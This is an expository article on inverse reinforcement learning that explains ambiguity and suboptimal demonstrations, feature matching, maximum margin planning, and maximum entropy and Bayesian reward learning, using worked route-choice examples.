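# Max-margin and probabilistic reward learning from suboptimal and ambiguous demonstrations

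## Learning a reward from imperfect and ambiguous demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function, from a record of its behaviour. A reward function gives a score to each situation or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications of IRL that include teaching a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator, predicting taxi drivers' routes, and anticipating pedestrians' movements.

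Learning a reward from demonstrations is useful in practice because people can often do a task without being able to write down a score for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could state the exact weights. Engineers who face this problem tend to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Providing a demonstration, which is a recorded run of someone doing the task, is usually easier.

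Learning a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and because people do not always do what they themselves consider best. Researchers developed two families of methods in response. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstration scores higher than every alternative by a margin, while maximum entropy and Bayesian methods treat the demonstration as a noisy sample from a distribution in which behaviour with higher reward is more likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still names margins and entropy as remedies for the first difficulty.

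### The inverse problem

Most work on IRL models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from a single run.

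A road network makes a convenient MDP. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built one for the area around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. The destination is a state where the trip ends and no further cost arises. (Cost is simply negative reward, and route planners usually work with cost.)

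A reward function could in principle assign a separate number to each of those 300,000 segments, which is far more than a few recorded trips can determine. Learners therefore usually describe each state by a short list of measured features and assume that reward is a weighted sum of them. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s, the feature counts of a trajectory y are the totals along it, and its reward follows from them:

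f(y) = φ(s₀) + φ(s₁) + φ(s₂) + …

reward(y) = w · f(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + wₖfₖ(y)

The weights w set how much each feature matters. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and the number of hard left turns. If the MDP has a discount factor γ below 1, the term for each successive step in the sum is multiplied by another factor of γ. If outcomes are random, a policy's expected feature counts replace the counts of a single trajectory.

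In the inverse problem, the learner has the MDP without its reward function, the definitions of the features, and a set of demonstrations, and must find the weights w that best explain the demonstrations. The methods differ mainly in how they define "best explain".

A small example will serve throughout. A commuter can drive to work by route A, which takes 20 minutes and has 5 turns, or by route B, which takes 21 minutes and has 6 turns. Minutes and turns are nuisances, so it is convenient to count them as negative: f(A) = (−20, −5) and f(B) = (−21, −6). Route A saves one minute and one turn, and

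f(A) − f(B) = (1, 1).

The weight w₁ is the value the commuter places on a minute saved, and w₂ is the value she places on a turn saved. The score gap between the routes is therefore d = w · (f(A) − f(B)) = w₁ + w₂. A learner must infer w₁ and w₂ from watching her drive.

### Ambiguity: too many rewards fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is large. It always includes the reward that equals zero everywhere, because every behaviour is optimal under that reward. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any demonstration, but it cannot explain why the demonstrator chose one behaviour over another. IRL is ill-posed in the sense that the data do not single out one reward.

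Many non-zero rewards also fit. Suppose the commuter always takes route A. That choice is optimal whenever w₁ + w₂ is at least zero, which is true of half of all possible weight pairs. She may care only about time, with weights (1, 0), or only about turns, with weights (0, 1). She may also enjoy turning but value her time more, with weights (2, −1). Multiplying any of these pairs by a positive number does not change which route is best.

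Forbidding the zero reward does not help much. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs, which excludes the zero function and fixes the scale. But a reward that is equal on every pair still meets these constraints, and it separates good behaviour from bad no better than zero does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward remains undetermined even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. For a class of problems with an added preference for randomness in the policy, they prove that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determine it up to a constant.

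Ng and Russell addressed this ambiguity with heuristics that choose, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as much as possible from other policies. The margin methods grew out of this idea. It is also an example of a common practice in the field, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes as adding constraints or assumptions until only one reward remains. The resulting reward then depends on those assumptions as well as on what the demonstrator did.

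### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy a demonstrator's performance without settling which reward is the true one. Their argument rests on the linear form of the reward. The expected reward of a policy is w · μ, where μ stands for its expected feature counts. Let μ_E be the expert's counts and μ_L the learner's. If the two differ by at most ε in Euclidean distance, then for every weight vector w of length at most 1,

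|w · μ_L − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_L − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The bound holds for all such weights, so it holds for the expert's true weights, whatever they are. A learner that matches the expert's feature counts therefore earns almost the same reward as the expert, as measured by the expert's true reward function.

To find such a policy, the algorithm first finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then solves the MDP for those weights, adds the resulting policy to its collection, and repeats. It stops when no weights leave the expert ahead by more than ε. Finally, it mixes the collected policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average counts come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also show that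 if the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the loss grows no faster than the largest error.

Abbeel and Ng say that their method leaves the reward unknown. It produces weights in each round, but the guarantee does not depend on those weights being right. The method also does not fully determine the behaviour. For example, a driver who alternates between a 20-minute route with 6 turns and a 24-minute route with 2 turns averages 22 minutes and 4 turns. Another driver who takes a 22-minute route with 4 turns every day has the same feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues' central complaint was that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, lead to the same counts, and feature matching offers no rule for choosing among them. They add that mixtures become unavoidable when the demonstrator behaves suboptimally, because no single optimal policy has the demonstrator's counts.

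Since the guarantee is relative to the expert, the learner also repeats the expert's mistakes. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, and she may not succeed. If the commuter takes the worse route on some mornings, a learner that matches her counts will take it just as often.

### Suboptimality: no sensible reward fits exactly

Her lapses are a problem of suboptimality, which discussions of IRL often conflate with ambiguity. Kim and colleagues measure suboptimality with a gap, defined for a given reward as the highest expected reward any policy could achieve minus the expected reward the demonstrator achieves. The gap is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for that reward. Ambiguity means that too many rewards bring the gap to zero, while suboptimality means that the demonstrator's true reward is not among them.

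The commuter example shows the difference. If she takes A on most mornings and B on the rest, a reward that makes both choices optimal must give the two routes equal scores, so w₁ + w₂ = 0. Either she cares about neither minutes nor turns, or she likes turns exactly as much as she dislikes minutes. Both readings fit the record perfectly, but neither is believable. The sensible reading is that she prefers A but sometimes fails to take it, which makes her behaviour suboptimal. A learner could use a thousand more mornings with the same two routes to estimate very precisely how often she takes B, but it still could not tell whether she minds the minute or the turn.

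Allowing for suboptimality tends to make ambiguity worse. If the learner accepts every reward under which the demonstrator's gap is at most some ε, rather than only those with a gap of zero, the set of acceptable rewards can only grow. Kim and colleagues reduce some of this ambiguity by combining several imperfect demonstrators, each with its own bound, and keeping only the rewards that satisfy every bound. Each additional demonstrator can only narrow this set or leave it unchanged. However, someone must specify in advance how suboptimal each demonstrator may be, and a bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

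Behaviour can look suboptimal for several reasons. The simplest is a slip, such as a commuter missing her turning. Slips are roughly random, so a model that adds noise to good behaviour describes them well.

Errors caused by habit are more persistent. Larcom, Rauch and Willems studied a strike in February 2014 that closed some London Underground stations and forced many commuters to try other routes. A significant fraction made lasting changes to their commute, which suggests that their old route had not been their best one. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, so poor information seems to be part of the cause. Such errors do not average out, because the same person repeats them every day.

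In other cases the person has a good reason that the learner cannot observe. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, fitted GPS devices to the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents and compared their trips with the fastest available routes. Only 13.5% of commuting trips matched the fastest route completely, and 21.7% matched it when differences of up to 10% were allowed. Among all trips, many of them short, about 34% matched completely. A later GPS study, *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, found a comparable figure of around 28%. In almost 90% of cases in Minneapolis–St. Paul, the chosen route took less than five minutes longer than the fastest. Zhu and Levinson suggest that some drivers were dropping off a child, stopping briefly for coffee, or choosing a road they liked for other reasons. A learner whose only feature is travel time would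 record all of these detours as mistakes, even when the driver had a good reason, such as taking a child to school.

The problem can also lie in the learner's planner, the program that computes the best behaviour for a given reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that a planner may cover only some of the relevant states and so be unable to describe what the person did. Before training on taxi data, they discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. The cyclic trips may be an example of this problem. If every road segment has some cost, the lowest-cost path to a destination never passes the same point twice, so a driver who circles the block is suboptimal under every such set of costs. But circling could be optimal in an MDP whose states also recorded whether the passenger had left the building.

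Only slips and habits like those of the London commuters are strictly suboptimal, meaning worse than another available choice under the demonstrator's own reward. Hidden features and limited planners make a demonstrator appear to err when they may be choosing perfectly well. The trajectories alone do not show which explanation is correct. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that an observer can explain any piece of behaviour by either a term in the reward or a bias in the person's planning. Every IRL method therefore needs some assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, even if only that the demonstrator does fairly well.

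### Imitating behaviour and discovering what someone wants

How much this matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Ng and Russell already had two uses in mind, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour, whereas a reward meant to capture what a person wants must represent those intentions accurately.

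The right test also depends on the purpose. Arora and Doshi argue against comparing the values of the learned and true rewards directly, since rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also distrust counting the states in which two policies agree, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They prefer to measure how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, which is possible in a simulation but not with a human demonstrator. With people, researchers usually test how well the model predicts held-out behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues, for instance, tested theirs on 7,403 held-out taxi trips. Success on such a test is good evidence that the model can imitate the drivers, but much weaker evidence that it has learned what they care about.

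The difference between the two aims matters when circumstances change. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both predict that the commuter will take route A, so either is enough to imitate her present journey. Suppose roadworks add two minutes to route A. It is then one minute slower than B but still has one turn fewer, so the difference in feature counts becomes (−1, 1). A learner that chose (1, 0) now predicts route B, while one that chose (0, 1) still predicts route A. At most one of them is right, and the earlier record of her driving could not have shown which.

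## How maximum margin planning learns a cost

Off-road robots usually have a perception system, which measures features such as slope, colour and vegetation at each point on a map, and a planner, which finds the path with the lowest total cost. The weights that turn features into costs are usually adjusted by hand. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed a method that learns them from example paths. Because a robot driving across open country meets new terrain on every trip, they designed the method to learn weights that also work where nobody has given a demonstration.

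Each training example is a map and a demonstration on that map. The maps, start points and goals can differ between examples, but the method learns one set of weights w for all of them. By contrast, Abbeel and Ng's feature matching looks for a policy that reproduces one expert's feature counts in one MDP.

### The quadratic program

The method looks for weights under which each demonstration scores higher than every other path on its map, and much higher than paths that are very different from it. The disagreement loss L(y) measures this difference. In its simplest form, L(y) counts the states on path y that the demonstration does not visit, so it is zero for the demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed count, which gives a low loss to a path that runs close beside the demonstration. Other measures also work if they are never negative and add up step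 by step along the path.

For n demonstrations y₁, …, yₙ, the program is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) × (β₁ζ₁^q + … + βₙζₙ^q)

subject to, for every i: w · fᵢ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y of [w · fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)]

The constraint requires the demonstration's reward plus a slack variable ζᵢ to be at least the maximum, over all paths y, of the path's reward plus its disagreement loss Lᵢ(y). If this holds with zero slack, the demonstration's reward is at least Lᵢ(y) higher than that of every path y. The single maximum replaces a separate constraint for each path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the map.

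The first term of the objective, ½‖w‖², keeps the weights small. Doubling w doubles every score gap, so with large enough weights, a demonstration that was only slightly ahead could meet any margin. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell), a later and fuller account of the method, points out that the margin would be meaningless without a limit on the size of w. The program therefore finds the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints.

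The second term penalizes slack, which lets a demonstration miss its margin. Slack is needed because there may be no weights that satisfy every constraint. The constant C sets the strength of the penalty, the factors βᵢ adjust for demonstrations of different lengths, and the exponent q is either 1 or 2. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents slack as the method's advantage over Abbeel and Ng's when the expert is imperfect, because the program can still return an informative reward.

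The commuter's choice of route is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose she demonstrates route A, and route B uses two road segments that A avoids, so L(B) = 2. The score gap between the routes is w₁ + w₂, and the constraint becomes

w₁ + w₂ + ζ ≥ 2.

With q = 1, β = 1 and C of at least 1, the optimal solution is w = (1, 1) with no slack. The program weights minutes and turns equally because this is the shortest weight vector that reaches a gap of 2. One standard objection to margins is that such a choice is arbitrary. With a lower penalty, C = 0.25, the solution shrinks to (0.25, 0.25), and a slack of 1.5 makes up the rest of the required gap. Route A still scores higher than B, but only by 0.5.

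The margin grows with disagreement because some mistakes are worse than others. A path that leaves the demonstrated road for a few metres is nearly right, so its cost can reasonably be close to that of the demonstrated path, but a path that cuts through a building should cost far more. The growing margin also gives a stronger theoretical guarantee. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich bound the total disagreement for a learner that solves planning problems one after another and sees the correct path after each. If some weights w* meet every margin, the total over n problems is at most ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), given features of bounded size and a suitable setting of the method. The average disagreement per problem therefore falls towards zero as n grows, and the bound does not depend on the size of the map. With the same margin for every wrong path, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with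 the map.

### From slack to a hinge loss

A general-purpose solver can handle this program on a small map. Ratliff and colleagues rewrite the maximum as linear constraints on state values, and the number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and examples. Even so, the resulting program is at least as hard to solve as a linear program for a single MDP. Fast planners such as A*, a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path, do much better on many such problems, so Ratliff and colleagues looked for a form of the program that could use them.

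They found it by removing the slack variables. Because slack adds to the objective, the best solution never uses more than it needs, and each ζᵢ equals the exact shortfall:

ζᵢ = max over y of [w · fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)] − w · fᵢ(yᵢ)

The shortfall cannot be negative, because the demonstration is itself one of the paths y and has a loss of zero. Substituting this expression into the objective and dividing by C gives a problem without constraints, where λ = 1/C:

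c(w) = (1/n) × Σᵢ βᵢ (max over y of [w · fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)] − w · fᵢ(yᵢ))^q + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This is a hinge loss with a penalty on large weights. In the commuter's case, with q = 1, the loss for her demonstration is max(0, 2 − d), where d is the score gap. The loss is zero when d is at least 2 and otherwise equals the shortfall. With q = 2 the shortfall is squared, so large shortfalls count for more relative to small ones. With only two alternatives, the program reduces to the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. The linear version is also used in operations research, where it is called the "augmented suboptimality loss". *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) uses it to fit a linear cost under which a known good solution is optimal.

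The hinge loss is useful because it limits how far the robot's actual path can depart from the demonstration. Let ŷ be the path that the planner chooses under w when no path receives a bonus. Since ŷ is the best path, w · f(ŷ) is at least w · f(yᵢ), and therefore

max over y of [w · f(y) + L(y)] − w · f(yᵢ) ≥ w · f(ŷ) + L(ŷ) − w · f(yᵢ) ≥ L(ŷ).

Lowering the hinge loss thus lowers an upper bound on the chosen path's disagreement. Minimising L(ŷ) directly would be much harder, because L(ŷ) jumps whenever a small change in w makes the planner switch to a different path. The hinge loss is continuous and convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

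### One step of learning

The hinge loss has corners, at weights where two paths tie for the maximum, and it has no gradient there. Ratliff and colleagues therefore use the subgradient method, which works like gradient descent but accepts, at a corner, the slope of any of the tied paths. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats the following steps:

1. For each training map, compute the reward of every state-action pair under the current w and add the pair's share of the disagreement loss.
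2. Run the planner on this loss-augmented reward to get its best path, y*.
3. Add up the features along y* and along the demonstration, and subtract one total from the other.
4. Move w a small step α towards the demonstration's counts and shrink it slightly.

For a single demonstration with β = 1 and q = 1, the update is

w ← w + α[f(demonstration) − f(y*)] − αλw.

With q = 2, the term in square brackets is also multiplied by twice the shortfall, so the examples that miss their margins by the most have the largest effect.

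For the commuter, take α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. At w = (0, 0) the routes tie, but the bonus of 2 makes the planner return B. The difference in counts is (1, 1), and the first update moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5). Route A now leads by 1, so an ordinary planner would choose it, but training continues because the required margin is 2. The next two updates bring the weights to about (0.88, 0.88) and (1.16, 1.16). Now A wins despite B's bonus, so the counts cancel and only the shrinkage changes the weights, taking them back to about (0.87, 0.87). After that, they keep moving around the solution, (1, 1), without settling on it. Ratliff and colleagues prove that, in general, a constant step size quickly brings the weights into a region around the minimum, while steps that shrink over time reach the minimum itself, but more slowly.

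*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the process on a terrain map, using a later version of the algorithm. The algorithm first assumes that all ground costs the same, so the planner returns a straight line to the goal. This line crosses a bush that the teacher drove around, so the algorithm raises the cost of ground with the bush's features. The teacher also drove over grass that the line missed, so the algorithm lowers the cost of grass. The cost of ground that both paths cross does not change. After one round, the planned path still runs over a rock, and the algorithm needs further rounds to correct it.

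*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) presents the algorithm with the disagreement loss subtracted from the cost, which is the same as adding it to the reward. This makes wrong turns look more attractive during training than they will in use. The planning problem keeps its original form because L adds up step by step, just as reward does. Training therefore needs only the best path from the planner, not a list of alternatives or a probability for each one. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the version for road networks takes a single call to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, followed by a subtraction.

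Some planners, such as A*, need every cost to be strictly positive, so after each update the learning algorithm moves any weights that break this rule back into the permitted range. On large problems, an exact planner may be too slow. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, show that a planner whose answer is guaranteed to be near-best still gives an approximate subgradient of the best score, and that learning tolerates approximate subgradients of the training loss. They acknowledge that the two kinds of approximation do not match, so the results do not provide a guarantee for approximate planners.

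### The 2006 experiments

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps divided into square cells, with moves allowed to any of the eight neighbouring cells. They used A* as the planner and set q = 2 throughout, so their results are for the squared hinge loss.

The first experiment used satellite imagery. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues reduced one overhead image to five colour classes and used these as features, along with smoothed copies that carried information about nearby cells. They trained the system twice, each time on a single demonstration. One demonstration followed a road. The other, according to their project page, *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, left the road quickly for thick vegetation and approached the goal under cover. In a separate region of the map, the costs learned from the first demonstration produced a path along the road, and those learned from the second produced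 a path through the trees. The features were the same both times, so the difference came from the demonstrations. The evidence consists of pictures of the maps and paths.

The second experiment used laser range data from a helicopter sweep. The features included the mean and spread of elevation, reflectance and colour. On parts of the map outside the training set, the learned paths often matched the demonstrator's, and where they did not, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. The authors compared the method with two alternatives:

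- **A next-action classifier.** It predicted which neighbouring cell the demonstrator would enter next, from the same features plus the distance and direction to the goal. Its predictions were typically right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get ten moves in a row right only about one time in five.
- **Hand-labelled costs.** A trainer marked regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from these labels. The trainer knew the planner well and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The resulting map looked reasonable, but the planner's paths on it were significantly worse.

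One chart compares the disagreement loss of maximum margin planning on unseen data with that of the hand-labelled costs, and the authors add that the classifier's loss was much larger than either. The rest of the evidence is visual. This evidence supports the claim that learning costs through a planner works better than predicting one move at a time. It does not show whether margin-based or probabilistic methods are better, because the authors tested no probabilistic method, and Ziebart and colleagues did not publish theirs until 2008.

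A 2007 paper by the same researchers tests the effect of the margin more directly, on a different task. They trained a system to read the letters of words with a linear hinge loss (q = 1) and compared three versions: one with no margin, one with the same margin for every wrong answer, and one with a margin that grew with the number of wrong letters. Each run used 600 training examples and 5,500 test examples. The growing margin gave noticeably fewer test errors than the other two, with an average error of 0.20.

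Measured results for robot navigation came with LEARCH, a nonlinear successor to maximum margin planning. *Learning to Search* demonstrates a weakness of the linear method using deliberately simple features, smoothed copies of a greyscale image. The best weighted sum of these features gave nearly the same cost everywhere, so the planner took the shortest path. Taking the exponential of the weighted sum allowed much larger differences in cost, and the system reproduced the expert's behaviour within six rounds. On satellite data for an area of about 60 square kilometres, Ratliff and colleagues report an average disagreement loss of 0.551 for LEARCH's costs and 0.675 for engineer-designed costs. They also drove Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, around two courses using both learned and engineer-designed cost maps. With the learned maps, it drove slightly further but faster, and the total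 cost recorded by its onboard sensors was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other.

### Copying behaviour without assuming a reward

All of these tests measure whether the planned path resembles the one a person would choose. This matches the stated goal of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, which is to mimic output behaviour, and they describe their method as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". They write that feature matching suits cases where one believes that the demonstrator is acting almost optimally in the MDP and that the learner can nearly reproduce her feature counts, which they consider strong assumptions. In maximum margin planning, the MDP only supplies a set of coherent paths to choose from, and the weights are settings that make the planner choose the right one.

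The method therefore succeeds if it reproduces the commuter's route, whether or not she really values a minute and a turn equally. Bagnell notes that such methods can also provide guarantees about the teacher's own reward, if she has one.

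## How maximum entropy and Bayesian methods learn a reward

A planner trained by maximum margin planning returns a single best path, so it cannot give the probability that the commuter will take route B tomorrow. Probabilistic methods give every path a probability and look for rewards that make the demonstrations likely. Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum entropy method in 2008 to choose among the many policies that match a demonstrator's feature counts. Ramachandran and Amir published a Bayesian method in 2007 to estimate how probable each possible reward is.

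### The distribution with the highest entropy

The earlier feature-matching example had three routes: 20 minutes with 6 turns, 24 minutes with 2 turns, and 22 minutes with 4 turns. A driver whose trips average 22 minutes and 4 turns could be mixing the routes in many proportions.

Ziebart and colleagues settle the matter with the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

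H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

The sum runs over all paths y. Entropy is zero when one path has all the probability and highest when all paths are equally likely. The principle is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known facts, because any other would favour some paths without a basis in those facts. For the driver above, this gives each route a probability of one third.

For the general case, let f̃ be the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The problem is then:

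maximise −Σ P(y) log P(y)

subject to Σ P(y) f(y) = f̃ and Σ P(y) = 1.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to multiply each constraint by an unknown number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the objective. With a vector w for the feature counts and a number μ for the total probability, this gives

−Σ P(y) log P(y) + w · (Σ P(y) f(y) − f̃) + μ(Σ P(y) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(y) is zero, so −log P(y) − 1 + w · f(y) + μ = 0. The logarithm of each path's probability therefore equals w · f(y) plus a constant that is the same for all paths:

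P(y) = exp(w · f(y)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(y)).

The vector w contains one multiplier for each feature, and w · f(y) has the same form as the reward of a path, so Ziebart and colleagues treat the multipliers as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. This is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its value). The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better options. It is not a separate parameter here because doubling w has the same effect as doubling β.

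The method determines a unique distribution over paths, but more than one reward may produce it. In the three-route example, minutes and turns add up to 26 on every route, so any weights with w₁ = w₂ make the routes equally likely. The formula gives a distribution over paths for a single vector w, although *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions.

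### Fitting the weights

The weights that solve this problem are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is

ℓ(w) = w · f̃ − log Z(w),

and its gradient is

∇ℓ(w) = f̃ − Σ P(y) f(y).

The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected counts under the model's current weights. If the demonstrations contain fewer turns than expected, a gradient step lowers the reward for each turn. The expected counts are an average over all paths, whereas maximum margin planning subtracts the counts from a single path.

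In a deterministic MDP, where each action has only one possible result, gradient steps cannot get stuck at a local maximum worse than the global one. At the maximum, the gradient is zero and the feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to a learner that samples its paths from P. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the likelihood can also be maximised when the reward is not linear in the features. The feature-matching justification then no longer holds, but the method still seems to work well in practice.

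With only a few demonstrations, f̃ is an uncertain estimate, so matching it exactly would fit noise. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's (2006) result that allowing a small mismatch in each count is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights. They fit the weights with an algorithm that has a similar effect.

### The backward and forward passes

The partition function Z(w) sums exp(w · f(y)) over every path y, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working through the MDP one step at a time, in two passes.

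The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each state s, a total Z(s) over all the ways of continuing from there. In a deterministic MDP, where action a leads from s to s′, the calculation is:

Z(s, a) = exp(reward(s)) × Z(s′)

Z(s) = the sum of Z(s, a) over all actions a

The calculation starts with a total of 1 at the destination and repeats for a large fixed number of steps. The probability of taking action a in state s is Z(s, a) / Z(s), the share of the total from paths that begin with a.

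The forward pass places a probability of 1 on the starting state and moves it through the network according to these action probabilities. Adding up the probability at each state over all time steps gives D(s), the expected number of visits to s. The expected feature counts are the sum of D(s)φ(s) over all states, which is all that is needed to compute the gradient.

Loops can make the partition function infinite, even if every road segment has a cost. Suppose a junction has three short loops back to itself, each with a cost of 1. Paths with one more lap contribute 3 × exp(−1), or about 1.10, times as much to the sum, so it grows without limit. With a cost of 2 per loop, the factor is about 0.41 and the sum is finite. Ziebart and colleagues note that if the demonstrations all end after a finite number of steps, the weights that maximise entropy must give a finite sum. For their taxi data,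 they also restricted the model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which made it faster and limited the number of cycles.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the 2008 algorithm computes the expected counts only approximately, and they report that the original authors confirmed this. Their own exact algorithm keeps one total for the beginnings of paths and another for the endings, and combines the two at each step. They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a small simulated grid with 16 states and random movement, using 50 demonstrations and 50 repetitions. They measured error as the value lost, under the true reward, by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The error averaged 55 for the exact algorithm and 634 for the 2008 algorithm, though this comparison comes from a single small environment.

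### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When actions have random results, a path depends partly on luck. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 solution was to multiply each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it:

P(y) ≈ exp(w · f(y)) × (product of the transition probabilities along y) / Z(w)

They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues later derived the same formula without approximation from a different problem, in which the learner matches the feature counts while staying as close as possible to the distribution produced by the environment's transition probabilities alone.

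The formula can nevertheless predict behaviour that no agent could produce. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can reach a goal by a long, safe path or try a shortcut that works half the time and otherwise leads to a very bad state. If a successful shortcut is worth 10, the safe path 8 and the bad state −100, then the safe path has a weight of exp(8), about 2,981, and the successful shortcut ½ exp(10), about 11,013. The failed shortcut has almost no weight. The model therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut and succeed about 79% of the time, although no policy can succeed that way more than 50% of the time. A sensible agent would avoid the shortcut, which is worth −45 on average.

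Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the problem to the way the earlier model treats chance. In effect, the agent pays a small penalty, the logarithm of an outcome's probability, to choose the outcome it wants. They replaced the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent knows when it acts:

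H = E[−log π(a₀ | s₀) − log π(a₁ | s₁) − …]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Maximising this quantity while matching the feature counts gives a set of equations that can be solved backwards from the end of the trip:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′))

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the ordinary equations for finding an optimal policy, with the maximum over actions replaced by a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The 2008 backward pass averages the exponentials of the values over chance outcomes, so one very good outcome can outweigh a disastrous one, whereas the causal method averages the values themselves. In the shortcut example, the causal method gives the shortcut a value of −45 and a probability of practically zero.

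A deterministic MDP has no randomness to average over, and Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal model then gives the same path probabilities as the 2008 model. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that, among all distributions that match the feature counts, the causal distribution has the lowest worst-case log loss, a score that penalises a forecaster for giving low probability to what happens. They tested both models on a simulated game in which three agents pursue or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes fail. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the 2008 model.

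### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy methods usually return one set of reward weights. To handle ambiguity, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps every reward that could explain the demonstrations and assigns each a probability.

Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents what the learner believes before seeing any demonstrations. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under a given reward R:

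P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The result is the posterior. For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir use a Boltzmann model of individual actions:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a, R))

Q*(s, a, R) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its state-action pairs. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a measure of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They assume that she is trying to maximise her reward, not exploring, and that her policy does not change over time.

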